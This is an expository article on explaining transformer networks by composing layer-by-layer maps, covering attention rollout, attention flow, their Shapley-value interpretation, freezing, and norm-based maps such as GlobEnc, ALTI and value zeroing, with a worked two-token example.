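# Explaining deep networks by composing layer-by-layer interaction maps

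## Explaining a network one layer at a time

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of many layers, each of which computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. The final numbers may represent a diagnosis, a class label or the next word of a text, and it is usually hard to tell which parts of the input they came from. One family of explanation methods assigns each layer a matrix that measures how much each item in the layer's output depends on each item in its input, then combines the matrices to link the network's output to the original input. The best-known examples are attention rollout, which multiplies matrices of attention weights, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer.

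A network is a composition of functions, f(x) = fL(… f2(f1(x)) …), with one function for each of its L layers. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) point out in *Mad Max* that if every layer only multiplied its input by a matrix and added a constant, the whole network would reduce to a single operation of the same kind. One matrix would then explain the network completely. Real networks have nonlinear functions between the matrices. A common one is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

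### Inside a transformer

Many of the methods concern the transformer, the architecture behind current language models and many image classifiers. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and small square patches in an image. In *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) train transformers to estimate a person's age from metabolic measurements, using each column of the data table as a token. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's state, and each layer updates all the states.

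Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, the layer multiplies each state by learned matrices to obtain a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. To update token i, it takes the dot product of i's query with the key of each token j and divides by the square root of the vectors' dimension. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights: it exponentiates every score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. Token i then receives the weighted average of the value vectors, after multiplication by one more learned matrix. (In a language model that generates text, token i can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens.)

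The attention weights form a matrix with one row for each receiving token. The matrix is row-stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row sums to one. The weights change with the input sentence because the queries and keys are computed from the states.

A layer usually runs several of these computations, called attention heads, side by side, each with its own learned matrices. In textbook descriptions, the layer joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is the same as each head adding its own output separately.

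A residual connection adds the attention output to the token's old state. A feed-forward block then processes each token separately. It multiplies the state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Another residual connection adds the result to the state. Modern models also normalize the state before each block. They subtract the mean of its entries, divide by the standard deviation, and apply a learned scale and shift, though some models, such as Llama 2, skip the subtraction.

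Only attention exchanges information between tokens, so its weights are an obvious starting point for a token-by-token explanation. But the weights leave out the value and output matrices, normalization and the feed-forward blocks, as Biccari and colleagues note.

### Attribution and faithfulness

An attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to a particular output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey dozens of ways to compute such scores and conclude that none is free of assumptions. "Contributed" can mean at least two things. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, distinguish methods that divide the output among the inputs from gradient methods, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in the inputs. The two can give very different results.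 In an example from Sarpong and Commey, the function 1 − e^(−5x) rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so a gradient method would give the input a low score even though the entire rise is due to it.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation agrees with what the network does. Researchers have no correct attribution for a large network to compare an explanation against, so they mostly test faithfulness by changing the input and recording the output.

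The simplest procedure removes one input at a time. For language models, Ferrando and colleagues describe deleting one token and recording how far the probability of the predicted word falls. This drop can serve as an attribution or as a check on another attribution. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) uses it to check attributions for classifiers of faults in electrical signals. The paper reports the rank correlation between each signal segment's score and the drop in probability when only that segment is blanked out.

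Removing one input at a time reveals little about inputs that back each other up, since the network can still use the one that remains. Ranked removal partly solves this problem. The tester removes the highest-scored input, then the next, and plots the output against the fraction removed. If the scores are faithful, this deletion curve falls early and the area under it is small. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the highest-scored parts first, so a large area is better. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score. *Learn to Rank* (2026) also removes the lowest-scored image regions first, which should preserve the classifier's accuracy until many regions are gone. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*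 (2026) removes tokens in twenty steps of 5% and records how often the predicted class changes.

These curves depend on how a pixel is "removed", which is a matter of convention. *Learn to Rank* averages its results over three replacements (black, the mean colour and a blurred copy), and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* uses two because earlier work had found the scores sensitive to such settings. A more serious problem is that an image full of holes may resemble nothing in the training data, so the output may fall because the image is strange and not because the missing part was important. Sarpong and Commey describe one remedy, which is to remove the highest-scored inputs throughout the dataset, train a new network on what is left, and compare its accuracy with that of a network trained on data with inputs removed at random. This test is fairer, but each point on the curve requires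 a full training run.

Researchers also compare scores with regions that people have marked. In the pointing game, an explanation scores a hit if its highest-scored pixel lies inside the marked region. A hit means that the explanation looks sensible to a person, but the network may still have relied on something outside the region. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on 3,064 brain scans on which radiologists had outlined the tumours. They trained it once in the ordinary way and once with an extra objective that rewarded consistent explanations when the scan was flipped or cropped. The extra objective raised the pointing-game hit rate from 27% to 36%. On the removal tests, the insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, the deletion score worsened from 0.36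 to 0.41, and a score based on removing whole regions stayed at 0.57. The experiment used one dataset and one random seed, so the sizes of these changes should be given little weight, but the results do seem enough to rule out treating agreement with the radiologists as a proxy for faithfulness.

### The unit, the layer map and the composition rule

A method that explains a network one layer at a time must first choose a unit to track across layers, such as a neuron, a token position or an image patch. It then needs a layer map for each layer, which is a matrix whose entry (i, j) measures how much output unit i depends on input unit j. Finally, it needs a composition rule to combine the layer maps across depth, for example by matrix product, maximum flow or summation.

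*Through Their Eyes* (2026) compares three methods for transformers on the last two of these points. Attention rollout averages each attention matrix with the identity matrix to account for the residual connection, then multiplies the results in sequence. AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation, keeps both positive and negative scores in its maps, and in this comparison the maps are added with weights that depend on depth. GLIMPSE weights attention by gradients, sets negative values to zero, rescales the rows and multiplies the maps from layer to layer. According to *Through Their Eyes*, the sum is numerically more stable. However, it does not multiply one layer's map by another's, so it includes influence that passes through an intermediate token only if the individual maps already do.

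Writers on layer maps often call the entries "interactions." Biccari and colleagues, for instance, use the term "interaction operators," where the interaction is the exchange between tokens from one layer to the next. Elsewhere in the literature on explanation, an interaction is a joint effect of several inputs that differs from the sum of their separate effects. *H-Sets* (2026), which searches for sets of image features with joint effects, accordingly lists layer-wise relevance propagation among its "non-interaction" baselines.

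### A product of layer maps is a sum over paths

The matrix product has a special standing among the composition rules. Take two layers with maps M1 and M2. Entry (i, j) of the product M2M1 is

M2(i, 1) × M1(1, j) + M2(i, 2) × M1(2, j) + …

with one term for each unit in the middle. Every term belongs to one path, a chain of units that leads from input j through a middle unit to output i, and its size is the product of the entries along the way. With more layers the chains grow longer, but the rule stays the same: the product adds up all paths from j to i.

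In a linear network, where each layer multiplies by its matrix and does nothing else, this bookkeeping is exact. The output is the product of all the matrices times x. If R is that product, input j contributes R(i, j) × xj to output i, and the contributions sum to the output. (If the layers add constants as well, the constants account for the remainder.)

Residual connections fit in without trouble. A layer that adds its own output to its input has the map I + A, where I is the identity matrix, and two such layers give

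(I + A2)(I + A1) = I + A1 + A2 + A2A1.

Ferrando et al. and Elhage et al. read the four terms as four routes through the network: past both layers, through layer 1 only, through layer 2 only, and through both. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) prove a general version for networks made of attention layers, where a route can pass through any one head at each layer or skip the layer. A network with 12 layers of 12 heads has 13^12 routes, about 23 trillion. Matrix multiplication sums them without listing each one.

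### Freezing

A transformer remains nonlinear in the proof by Dong and colleagues because the attention matrices along each route depend on the entire input. To describe each layer with one matrix, a method has to treat such input-dependent quantities as constants, a step known as freezing. Elhage and colleagues explain freezing as running the model twice, recording the attention weights on the first run and reusing them on the second instead of recomputing them. In a network with only attention layers, the output scores are then a linear function of the tokens.

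Other components need the same treatment. A ReLU becomes a gate fixed at 1 if its input was positive and 0 otherwise. Balestriero and Baraniuk show that a network of such pieces multiplies a given input by a matrix and adds a constant. Normalization becomes linear, up to a constant shift, once the standard deviation is held fixed. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) applied the idea to complete language models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. He froze the attention weights, the normalization factors and the nonlinear part of the feed-forward blocks, then computed the resulting matrices separately for each input sentence. Multiplying these matrices by the sentence's token vectors reproduced the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision. Using the model's true derivative in the same way did not reproduce the output.

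Golden is explicit that the match holds only at the sentence in question, not at nearby inputs. For example, let f(x) = a(x) × x, where a(x) stands for an attention weight. Freezing a at its current value gives the exact output, a × x, but the derivative of f is a(x) + a′(x) × x, and freezing drops the second term. *Weight Feedback Computes the Jacobian Transpose Locally in Modern Deep Networks* (2026) states that the frozen version of attention gives the correct derivative only if the weights do not change with the input. Freezing ReLU gates usually preserves the derivative because a small change of input usually flips none of them, whereas almost any change shifts attention weights.

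A frozen network shows exactly how the output divides among the inputs, taking the attention weights as given, but this does not guarantee a correct prediction of what would happen if an input changed.

### A two-token example

A very small network makes the difference concrete. It has two tokens, and the state of each is a single number: x = (2, 1). There are two attention layers with one head each, residual connections in both, and no normalization or feed-forward block. The attention matrices for this input are

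A1 = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.2, 0.8]] and A2 = [[0.6, 0.4], [0.5, 0.5]].

The value weight, which multiplies each state before attention averages them, is +1 in layer 1 and −1 in layer 2.

In layer 1, token 1 receives 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 and adds it to its old state of 2, which gives 3.5. Token 2 receives 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 and adds it to its old state of 1, which gives 2.2. In layer 2, the attention average for token 1 is 0.6 × 3.5 + 0.4 × 2.2 = 2.98. The value weight makes this negative, so the output for token 1 is 3.5 − 2.98 = 0.52.

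With attention frozen, the layer maps are

M1 = I + A1 = [[1.5, 0.5], [0.2, 1.8]] and M2 = I − A2 = [[0.4, −0.4], [−0.5, 0.5]].

Four paths lead to output token 1:

| Path | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| input 1 → middle 1 → output 1 | 0.4 × 1.5 × 2 | 1.20 |
| input 1 → middle 2 → output 1 | −0.4 × 0.2 × 2 | −0.16 |
| input 2 → middle 1 → output 1 | 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 | 0.20 |
| input 2 → middle 2 → output 1 | −0.4 × 1.8 × 1 | −0.72 |

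Input 1 therefore contributes 1.04 and input 2 contributes −0.52, which add up to the output of 0.52. Every entry of A1 and A2 is positive. The negative contribution comes from the value weight in layer 2, and nobody could recover it from the attention weights alone.

One can test these figures by removing token 2, but the result depends on the method. Setting its state to zero while keeping the attention weights fixed raises output token 1 from 0.52 to 1.04, as the contribution of −0.52 implies. Deleting token 2 from the sequence leaves only token 1, so softmax gives token 1 a weight of 1 in both layers. Its state goes from 2 to 2 + 2 = 4 and then to 4 − 4 = 0. The output falls by 0.52, which implies that token 2 contributed +0.52 rather than −0.52. The two tests disagree only because deleting token 2 shifts its attention weight to token 1.

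## Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced attention rollout and attention flow in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* because attention weights are hard to interpret directly. In the upper layers of a transformer, each state is already a mixture of many input tokens, so a large weight on position 3 in layer 6 does not mean the model is drawing on the third word of the sentence. In the small model that Abnar and Zuidema trained, the weights above the third layer were also almost uniform, so plotting them revealed very little. Both methods trace the weights back to the input layer using only the attention matrices.

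### Rollout step by step

Rollout has four steps:

1. Average the attention matrices of all the heads in a layer, to get one matrix A per layer.
2. Replace A with 0.5A + 0.5I to allow for the residual connection.
3. Multiply the matrices from the bottom layer up, placing each new layer's matrix on the left.
4. Read off the row for the output token of interest. In a classifier this is usually the CLS token, an extra token whose final state determines the predicted class.

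The second step simplifies attention by ignoring the value and output matrices. Without them, an attention layer with its residual connection would multiply the states by A + I. Every row of A + I sums to 2, so (A + I)/2 is row-stochastic. Products of row-stochastic matrices are also row-stochastic, so each row of the product divides a total of 1 among the input tokens.

The two-token example has one head per layer, so there is nothing to average. The second step gives

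0.5A1 + 0.5I = [[0.75, 0.25], [0.1, 0.9]] and 0.5A2 + 0.5I = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.25, 0.75]].

The scores for output token 1 are the first row of the product:

- input 1: 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.62
- input 2: 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.38

With attention frozen, token 1 contributed 1.04 to the output and token 2 contributed −0.52. Rollout ranks the two tokens correctly but attributes 38% of the output to token 2, even though token 2 lowers it.

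If the value weight in layer 2 were +1 instead of −1, each true layer map would be twice its rollout map, and the output would be 4 × (0.62 × 2 + 0.38 × 1) = 6.48. So rollout is exact, up to a constant factor, for a network that has only attention and residual connections and in which every value weight is 1. Even then, its scores are multipliers on the inputs, not the inputs' contributions to the output. Input 1 would supply 4.96 of the 6.48, or 77% rather than 62%, because its state is twice that of input 2.

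Real transformers differ from this ideal network in several ways. Rollout treats an attention weight as the proportion of information that one token passes to another. But a token passes on its value vector, so a token with a short value vector contributes little however much attention it receives. Rollout also gives attention and the residual connection equal importance in every layer, whatever their sizes, and it counts all heads equally. None of its entries can be negative. It also assumes that feed-forward blocks don't change the mixture of information in each token's state. These blocks cannot move information between tokens, but they may remove information that came from one token and keep information that came from another.

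The procedure's scores also do not depend on the class being explained. A photograph of a cat and a dog gets the same scores whether the class is "cat" or "dog". Later variants address this limitation by using gradients.

### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the adjusted matrices from the second step but treats each weight as the capacity of an edge. An input token's score is the largest amount that can flow between it and the output token if no edge exceeds its capacity and every unit in between passes on exactly what it receives. Standard algorithms exist for this problem, which graph theory calls the maximum-flow problem.

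A path can carry no more than its narrowest edge allows, so the minimum of the weights along the path takes the place of their product. In general one cannot add up the paths, because two of them may share an edge and together exceed its capacity. In a two-layer network, however, the paths between a given input and output never share an edge, and the example is easy to solve by hand:

- input 1: min(0.8, 0.75) + min(0.2, 0.1) = 0.85
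- input 2: min(0.8, 0.25) + min(0.2, 0.9) = 0.45

The scores sum to 1.30 because each one is calculated separately, with the network's full capacity available. Like rollout, flow gives token 2 a positive score, since a capacity cannot be negative.

A token's flow score is never smaller than its rollout score. If one unit leaves the output token and splits at every step in the proportions rollout uses, no edge exceeds its capacity, so the rollout score is always a possible flow. Abnar and Zuidema accordingly describe flow as the most that could reach a token and rollout as a stricter estimate. In their plots, rollout scores were concentrated on a few tokens, while flow scores were spread more evenly over the most attended ones.

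Flow takes much more computation than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that, for d layers and n tokens, rollout takes on the order of d × n² operations, if one needs only a single row, and flow takes d² × n⁴. With 12 layers and 500 tokens, these expressions come to 3 million and 9 trillion. In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) suggest saving time by skipping or merging layers and grouping tokens, which loses some accuracy.

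### Are attention flows Shapley values?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, offered a theoretical reason to prefer flow. In game theory, the Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Each player's share is the average amount they add to the payoff when they join, taken over every possible joining order. It is the only rule that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, such as giving nothing to a player who never changes the payoff.

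They first argue that raw attention weights cannot be Shapley values. Shapley values must add up to the whole payoff, so the payoff would have to be the total attention. But the attention each token gives sums to exactly 1, so each token would add the same amount to the payoff when it joined and have the same Shapley value. This contradicts the fact that some tokens receive more attention than others. They add that the same argument rules out rollout.

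For attention flow, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treat the tokens of one layer as the players and the total flow through the network as the payoff. The maximum-flow algorithm runs once on the entire graph, and each token's score is the flow through it. Tokens in the same layer are not connected, so they reason that blocking one leaves the flow through the others unchanged. Each token would then add a fixed amount to the payoff no matter when it joined, and that amount would be its Shapley value.

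Metzger and colleagues found the mistake in this step. Two tokens with no direct connection can still compete for capacity elsewhere in the network, so the flow one adds may depend on whether the other is already included. In the two-token example, input tokens 1 and 2 can carry 0.85 and 0.45 alone but only 1.0 together, because the edges at output token 1 have capacities of 0.8 and 0.2. Token 2 therefore adds 0.45 if it joins first and 0.15 if it joins second. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.30, which leaves 0.70 for token 1.

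Another difficulty is that a network can have many maximum flows, as Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) point out in *Generalized Attention Flow*. In the example, input 1's share can be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.85 with the total flow still at 1.0. Rollout's division into 0.62 and 0.38 is one of these maximum flows. A run of the algorithm returns only one of them, and another algorithm might return a different one.

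Both groups proposed repairs. Metzger and colleagues compute each token's score as a separate maximum flow, as Abnar and Zuidema had done. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a penalty that grows as the flow on any edge approaches zero or the edge's capacity, which leaves a single best solution. Both define the payoff of a set of tokens as the sum of the tokens' scores. With this kind of payoff, any scores are Shapley values, including the rollout scores that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky meant to exclude. Metzger and colleagues themselves call the result trivial.

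Even a sound proof would show little about faithfulness, because the payoff is an amount of attention, not the model's output. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that the total flow does not measure whether a prediction is correct, though they think it reflects the model's confidence. For a single output token, it cannot reflect confidence either, because the total is always 1. In the example, it would be 1 whether the network produced 0.52 or, with the other value weight, 6.48.

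### The original experiments

Abnar and Zuidema tested their methods on a transformer with 6 layers and 8 heads, which they trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. For example, the verb after "the key to the cabinets" should agree with "key". The task is a good test because we know which word should matter, and the model got 96% of cases right.

For each of 2,000 test sentences, they replaced the tokens one at a time with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then computed the rank correlation between these blank-out scores and the attention scores of the CLS token. The averages were:

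| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, which feeds the classifier, rollout and flow did far better than raw attention. This result made the methods popular. However, raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, almost as high as either method at its best. The comparison with input gradients was similar. The last-layer correlations were 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow, while raw attention in the first layer scored 0.53. On this model, rollout would therefore have added little for someone who already knew to use the first layer.

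The first column gives another reason for caution, because the measure seems quite sensitive to the rank of the CLS token, which is not part of the sentence. In layer 1, rollout and raw attention differ only in the identity matrix, which raises the score that the CLS token gives itself and leaves the order of the other tokens unchanged. Yet the correlation drops from 0.69 to 0.32.

Results on a pretrained model were much weaker. Abnar and Zuidema tested DistilBERT, a compact version of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. On 100 samples, the last-layer correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Across layers and methods, the correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.14. Correlations this low make all three methods poor substitutes for gradients, and the small differences between them hardly matter.

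They also looked at how BERT fills in a missing pronoun. In one sentence, both rollout and flow favoured the person whose pronoun the model predicted, and in another only flow did. They judged flow more reliable based on all these results, but two sentences and one small model are weak evidence for a general ranking.

### Models that read from left to right

All these experiments used transformers in which every token can attend to every other. Models that generate text use causal masking, which hides later tokens from earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would favour the first tokens of the input in these models, and advised users to normalize for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

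A small case shows how the tilt arises. Suppose three tokens pass through two attention layers without residual connections, and each token attends equally to itself and every earlier token. After one layer, the third token draws a third of its information from each position. After two layers, the shares from the first, second and third positions are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. The first token's share grows because its information also reaches the third position through the second, while the third token's information must remain at its own position through both layers.

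*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives a formula for this case in a very long text. With H layers, a token's influence is proportional to (ln(1/x))^(H − 1), where x is the token's relative position, from 0 at the start of the text to 1 at the end. Under this formula, the first tenth of the text has 10% of the influence after one layer, 33% after two and 60% after three. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in causal networks made only of attention, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers accumulate, even when the attention weights depend on the content.

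It is not clear that this tilt toward the first token should be corrected. If a network passes information in proportion to its attention weights, the first token has the influence that rollout assigns to it, and normalizing would hide a real effect. Wu and colleagues use the result to explain why language models favour early positions. The fixed weight of one half matters when estimating how much of the tilt remains in models with residual connections.

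Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, tested that weight on ten language models with 28 to 80 layers. They used gradients to measure how strongly each position in a 256-token text influenced the next-word prediction, and averaged over many texts to get a profile for each model. The profiles were often U-shaped, with high influence at both ends. They then compared these profiles with those from three versions of rollout. They measured the error as the average distance influence would have to move for the profiles to match, as a fraction of text length. Over three collections of text, the mean error was 0.62 with no residual connection and 0.60 with the standard weight of one half. It fell to 0.09 when they estimated the weight for each layer from the sizes of the attention output and of the states before and after it. Blanking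 out tokens instead of using gradients gave similar results.

This is strong evidence against weighting attention and the residual connection equally in deep language models, though it concerns average effects of position. Herasimchyk and colleagues deliberately removed most of the content of individual sentences from their layer maps, so the study does not show that the corrected version finds the right words in a given sentence. The gain also depends on text length. At 2,048 tokens, three models with about 7 billion parameters had errors of 0.15 to 0.20 with the standard weight and 0.14 to 0.16 with the measured ones.

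Measured weights do not solve the sign problem either. In the two-token example, the formula gives attention a weight of 0.46 in layer 1 and 0.49 in layer 2, which changes the rollout scores only from 0.62 and 0.38 to 0.64 and 0.36.

### "Attention is not explanation"

Rollout appeared during a dispute over whether attention weights explain anything. The dispute takes its name from *Attention is not Explanation*, a 2019 paper in which Jain and Wallace studied attention in recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one word at a time. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky sum up the case against attention in two objections: attention weights correlate poorly with other measures of importance, and quite different weights can lead to the same prediction.

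Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), among others, replied that attention weights can still be useful. Abnar and Zuidema agreed that it is wrong to equate attention with explanation, but held that attention can offer plausible and meaningful interpretations.

Other measures of importance also disagree with one another, which weakens the objection about poor correlation. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A low correlation between attention and gradients might therefore reflect a problem with the gradients. It is stronger evidence against attention when attention also disagrees with the results of removing tokens, as raw attention did in the upper layers of the verb model.

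Different attention weights can give the same prediction. If both tokens in the running example had a state of 2, the attention average in layer 1 would be 2 whatever the weights were. A weight of 0.9 on token 1 would then not show that the prediction depended on attending to that token, though it would still correctly describe where the 2 came from in that calculation. This is an objection to treating a high weight as the reason for a prediction, but not to using attention weights as one factor in an account of the computation.

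Rollout addresses only part of the criticism, because it accounts for the mixing of tokens across layers but still relies on attention weights alone. Some recent users accordingly make weaker claims for it. Biccari and colleagues, who apply it to metabolic data, call it a diagnostic of how attention spreads information and do not treat its scores as faithful attributions.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

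Researchers now use rollout mostly as a baseline for newer methods, and its results are mixed. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht masked the highest-scored 10% to 90% of tokens in five text-classification datasets and averaged the drop in the predicted class's probability, where a larger drop is better. Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets. On Yelp reviews, the drop was 0.26 for rollout and 0.38 for raw attention. Their version of attention flow, which has a unique solution, beat raw attention on four of the five. They ran the benchmark to promote their own method, which weights attention by gradients, but they had no evident stake in how the older methods ranked. The results fit Abnar and Zuidema's preference for flow and cast doubt on whether rollout reliably improves on the raw attention weights it starts from.

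In image analysis, a common alternative to rollout is Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the feature maps of a late layer. *TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) compares the two on a network that outlines foot ulcers and reports that Grad-CAM's heatmaps were generally better centred on the wound. Both methods did poorly on a stricter measure, overlap with the wound's true outline, with rollout scoring 0.053 and Grad-CAM 0.011 out of a possible 1.

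Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, obtained a more favourable result for rollout on maps of defects in silicon wafers. They applied rollout to a small vision transformer and Grad-CAM to three other networks, then blacked out the highest-scored pixels first. The area under the deletion curve, which should be small, was 0.21 for rollout and between 0.43 and 0.53 for Grad-CAM. Because the two methods ran on different networks, the gap could have come from the networks, so they also tested all four with RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes. The area was then about 0.1 for every network, so the gap seems to come from the explanation methods. However, this also means that RISE, which doesn't use the network's internals, scored better than rollout on the vision transformer. When they blurred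 the pixels instead of blacking them out, the order of the networks reversed.

A further difficulty in large models is that the rows of the rollout matrix grow more alike with depth. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) found that the rows were nearly identical in a 24-layer image model, even though the model's states remained distinct.

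## Layer maps built from vectors instead of attention weights

Rollout ignores the length of the value vectors, which can cause large errors. Suppose token i gives a weight of 0.9 to token 1 and 0.1 to token 2. After multiplication by the output matrix, token 1's value vector has length 0.1 and token 2's has length 5. Token 1 then adds a vector of length 0.09 and token 2 adds one of length 0.5, but rollout ranks token 1 higher because it uses only the attention weights.

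Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured these lengths in the base version of BERT on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. In one attention head, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The separator token, which marks the end of each paragraph, attracts very large weights, but the heads that attend to it most tend to give it short vectors (the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69). This supports earlier researchers' suspicion that a head attends to the separator when there is nothing useful to collect. BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words through shorter vectors rather than lower attention weights. Rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while word frequency had almost no relation to attention weight (0.06).

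### The output as a sum of vectors

To build a layer map from vectors, one first writes the attention block's output for token i as a sum with one term per input token. Within a head h, token j contributes its attention weight times a transformed vector:

α^h(i, j) × f^h(xj), where f^h(x) = (x WV + bV) WO.

WV and WO are the head's value and output matrices, and bV is a constant vector. Adding up the heads gives a single vector z(i, j) for each pair of tokens. The residual connection adds the old state xi to z(i, i) and does not change the other terms.

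Normalization is harder, because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on all the terms together. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, showed that it still splits exactly. If y is the sum of vectors y1, y2, …, then

LN(y) = g(y1) + g(y2) + … + β, where g(yj) = γ ⊙ (yj − m(yj)) / s(y).

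Here m is the mean of a vector's entries, s(y) is the standard deviation of the complete sum, γ and β are the learned scale and shift, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The formula works because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means and every term has the same divisor. The output for token i is therefore a sum of vectors T(i, j), one from each input token, plus a constant. BERT normalizes after the residual connection. In models that normalize first, the same step goes before the value matrix.

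In the two-token example, each vector is a single number. In layer 1, token 1's new state of 3.5 is the sum of 3.0 from input 1 and 0.5 from input 2. Token 2's new state of 2.2 is the sum of 0.4 from input 1 and 1.8 from input 2. In layer 2, the output of 0.52 is the sum of 1.4 from middle token 1 and −0.88 from middle token 2.

### Turning each vector into a score

The simplest layer map uses the Euclidean length, or norm, of each vector:

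c(i, j) = ‖T(i, j)‖.

One can also use norms to measure how much a layer mixes tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues divided the length of everything that reaches token i from other tokens by that length plus the length of what token i keeps from itself. This ratio averaged 18.8% for BERT-base. Attention weights alone would give 97.1%, and rollout's equal weighting of attention and the residual connection would give 48.6%. The ratio was 16.2% for RoBERTa-base, a retrained variant of BERT, 15% for BERT-large, and 37% for the very small BERT-tiny. Rollout therefore seems to overstate the mixing in each layer of these models by a factor of two or three.

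This ratio does not measure how much context a state contains. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) argue in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* that the state carried by the residual connection already contains context mixed in by earlier layers, so even a small amount of mixing per layer can add up.

**GlobEnc.** Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, extended the norms to the end of the layer, where BERT normalizes a second time:

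c(i, j) = ‖γ2 ⊙ (T(i, j) − m(T(i, j))) / s2(i)‖.

γ2 is the second normalization's learned scale, and s2(i) is the standard deviation of token i's state after the feed-forward block has added its output. GlobEnc leaves out the feed-forward vectors themselves because the block is nonlinear. The block affects the scores only through s2(i), which is the same for every j, so even this influence disappears if one rescales each row to sum to 1. GlobEnc then multiplies the layer maps as rollout does, but without adding another identity matrix, since the vectors already include the residual connection.

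**ALTI.** Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, gave two reasons to distrust norms. The vectors T(i, j) point in many directions, so a long one need not bring the result closer to where it ends up. And a few entries of BERT's states are extremely large, which a Euclidean norm exaggerates by squaring them. ALTI instead scores each vector by its closeness to the output yi of the attention block:

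c(i, j) = max(0, ‖yi‖₁ − ‖yi − T(i, j)‖₁), divided by the sum of the same quantity over all j.

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The map covers attention, the residual connection and the first normalization. A vector that points away from the result scores zero, so a token that opposes the result looks the same as one that has no effect.

**Value zeroing.** Mohebbi and colleagues do not split the output at all. They replace the value vector of token j with zeros in every head, recompute the layer's output for token i, and record how far it moved:

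c(i, j) = distance between token i's output with and without token j's value vector.

The score is the cosine distance between the two outputs, which depends on the angle between them and not on their lengths. The queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights do not change. Because the score comes from the layer's final output, it includes the feed-forward block without approximation. But the residual connection also stays intact, so c(i, i) measures only what token i receives from itself through attention. The method must recompute each layer once per token.

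### What a score leaves out

All four methods end with a matrix of non-negative numbers for each layer, and all four multiply these matrices to explain the whole network. In the example, norms with each row scaled to sum to 1 give

layer 1: [[0.857, 0.143], [0.182, 0.818]] and layer 2, first row: [0.614, 0.386].

The product assigns 0.614 × 0.857 + 0.386 × 0.182 = 0.60 to input 1 and 0.40 to input 2, which is no better than rollout's 0.62 and 0.38. The vectors in layer 2 correctly showed a contribution of −0.88, but taking the norm drops the minus sign, leaving 0.88, and the later steps cannot restore it.

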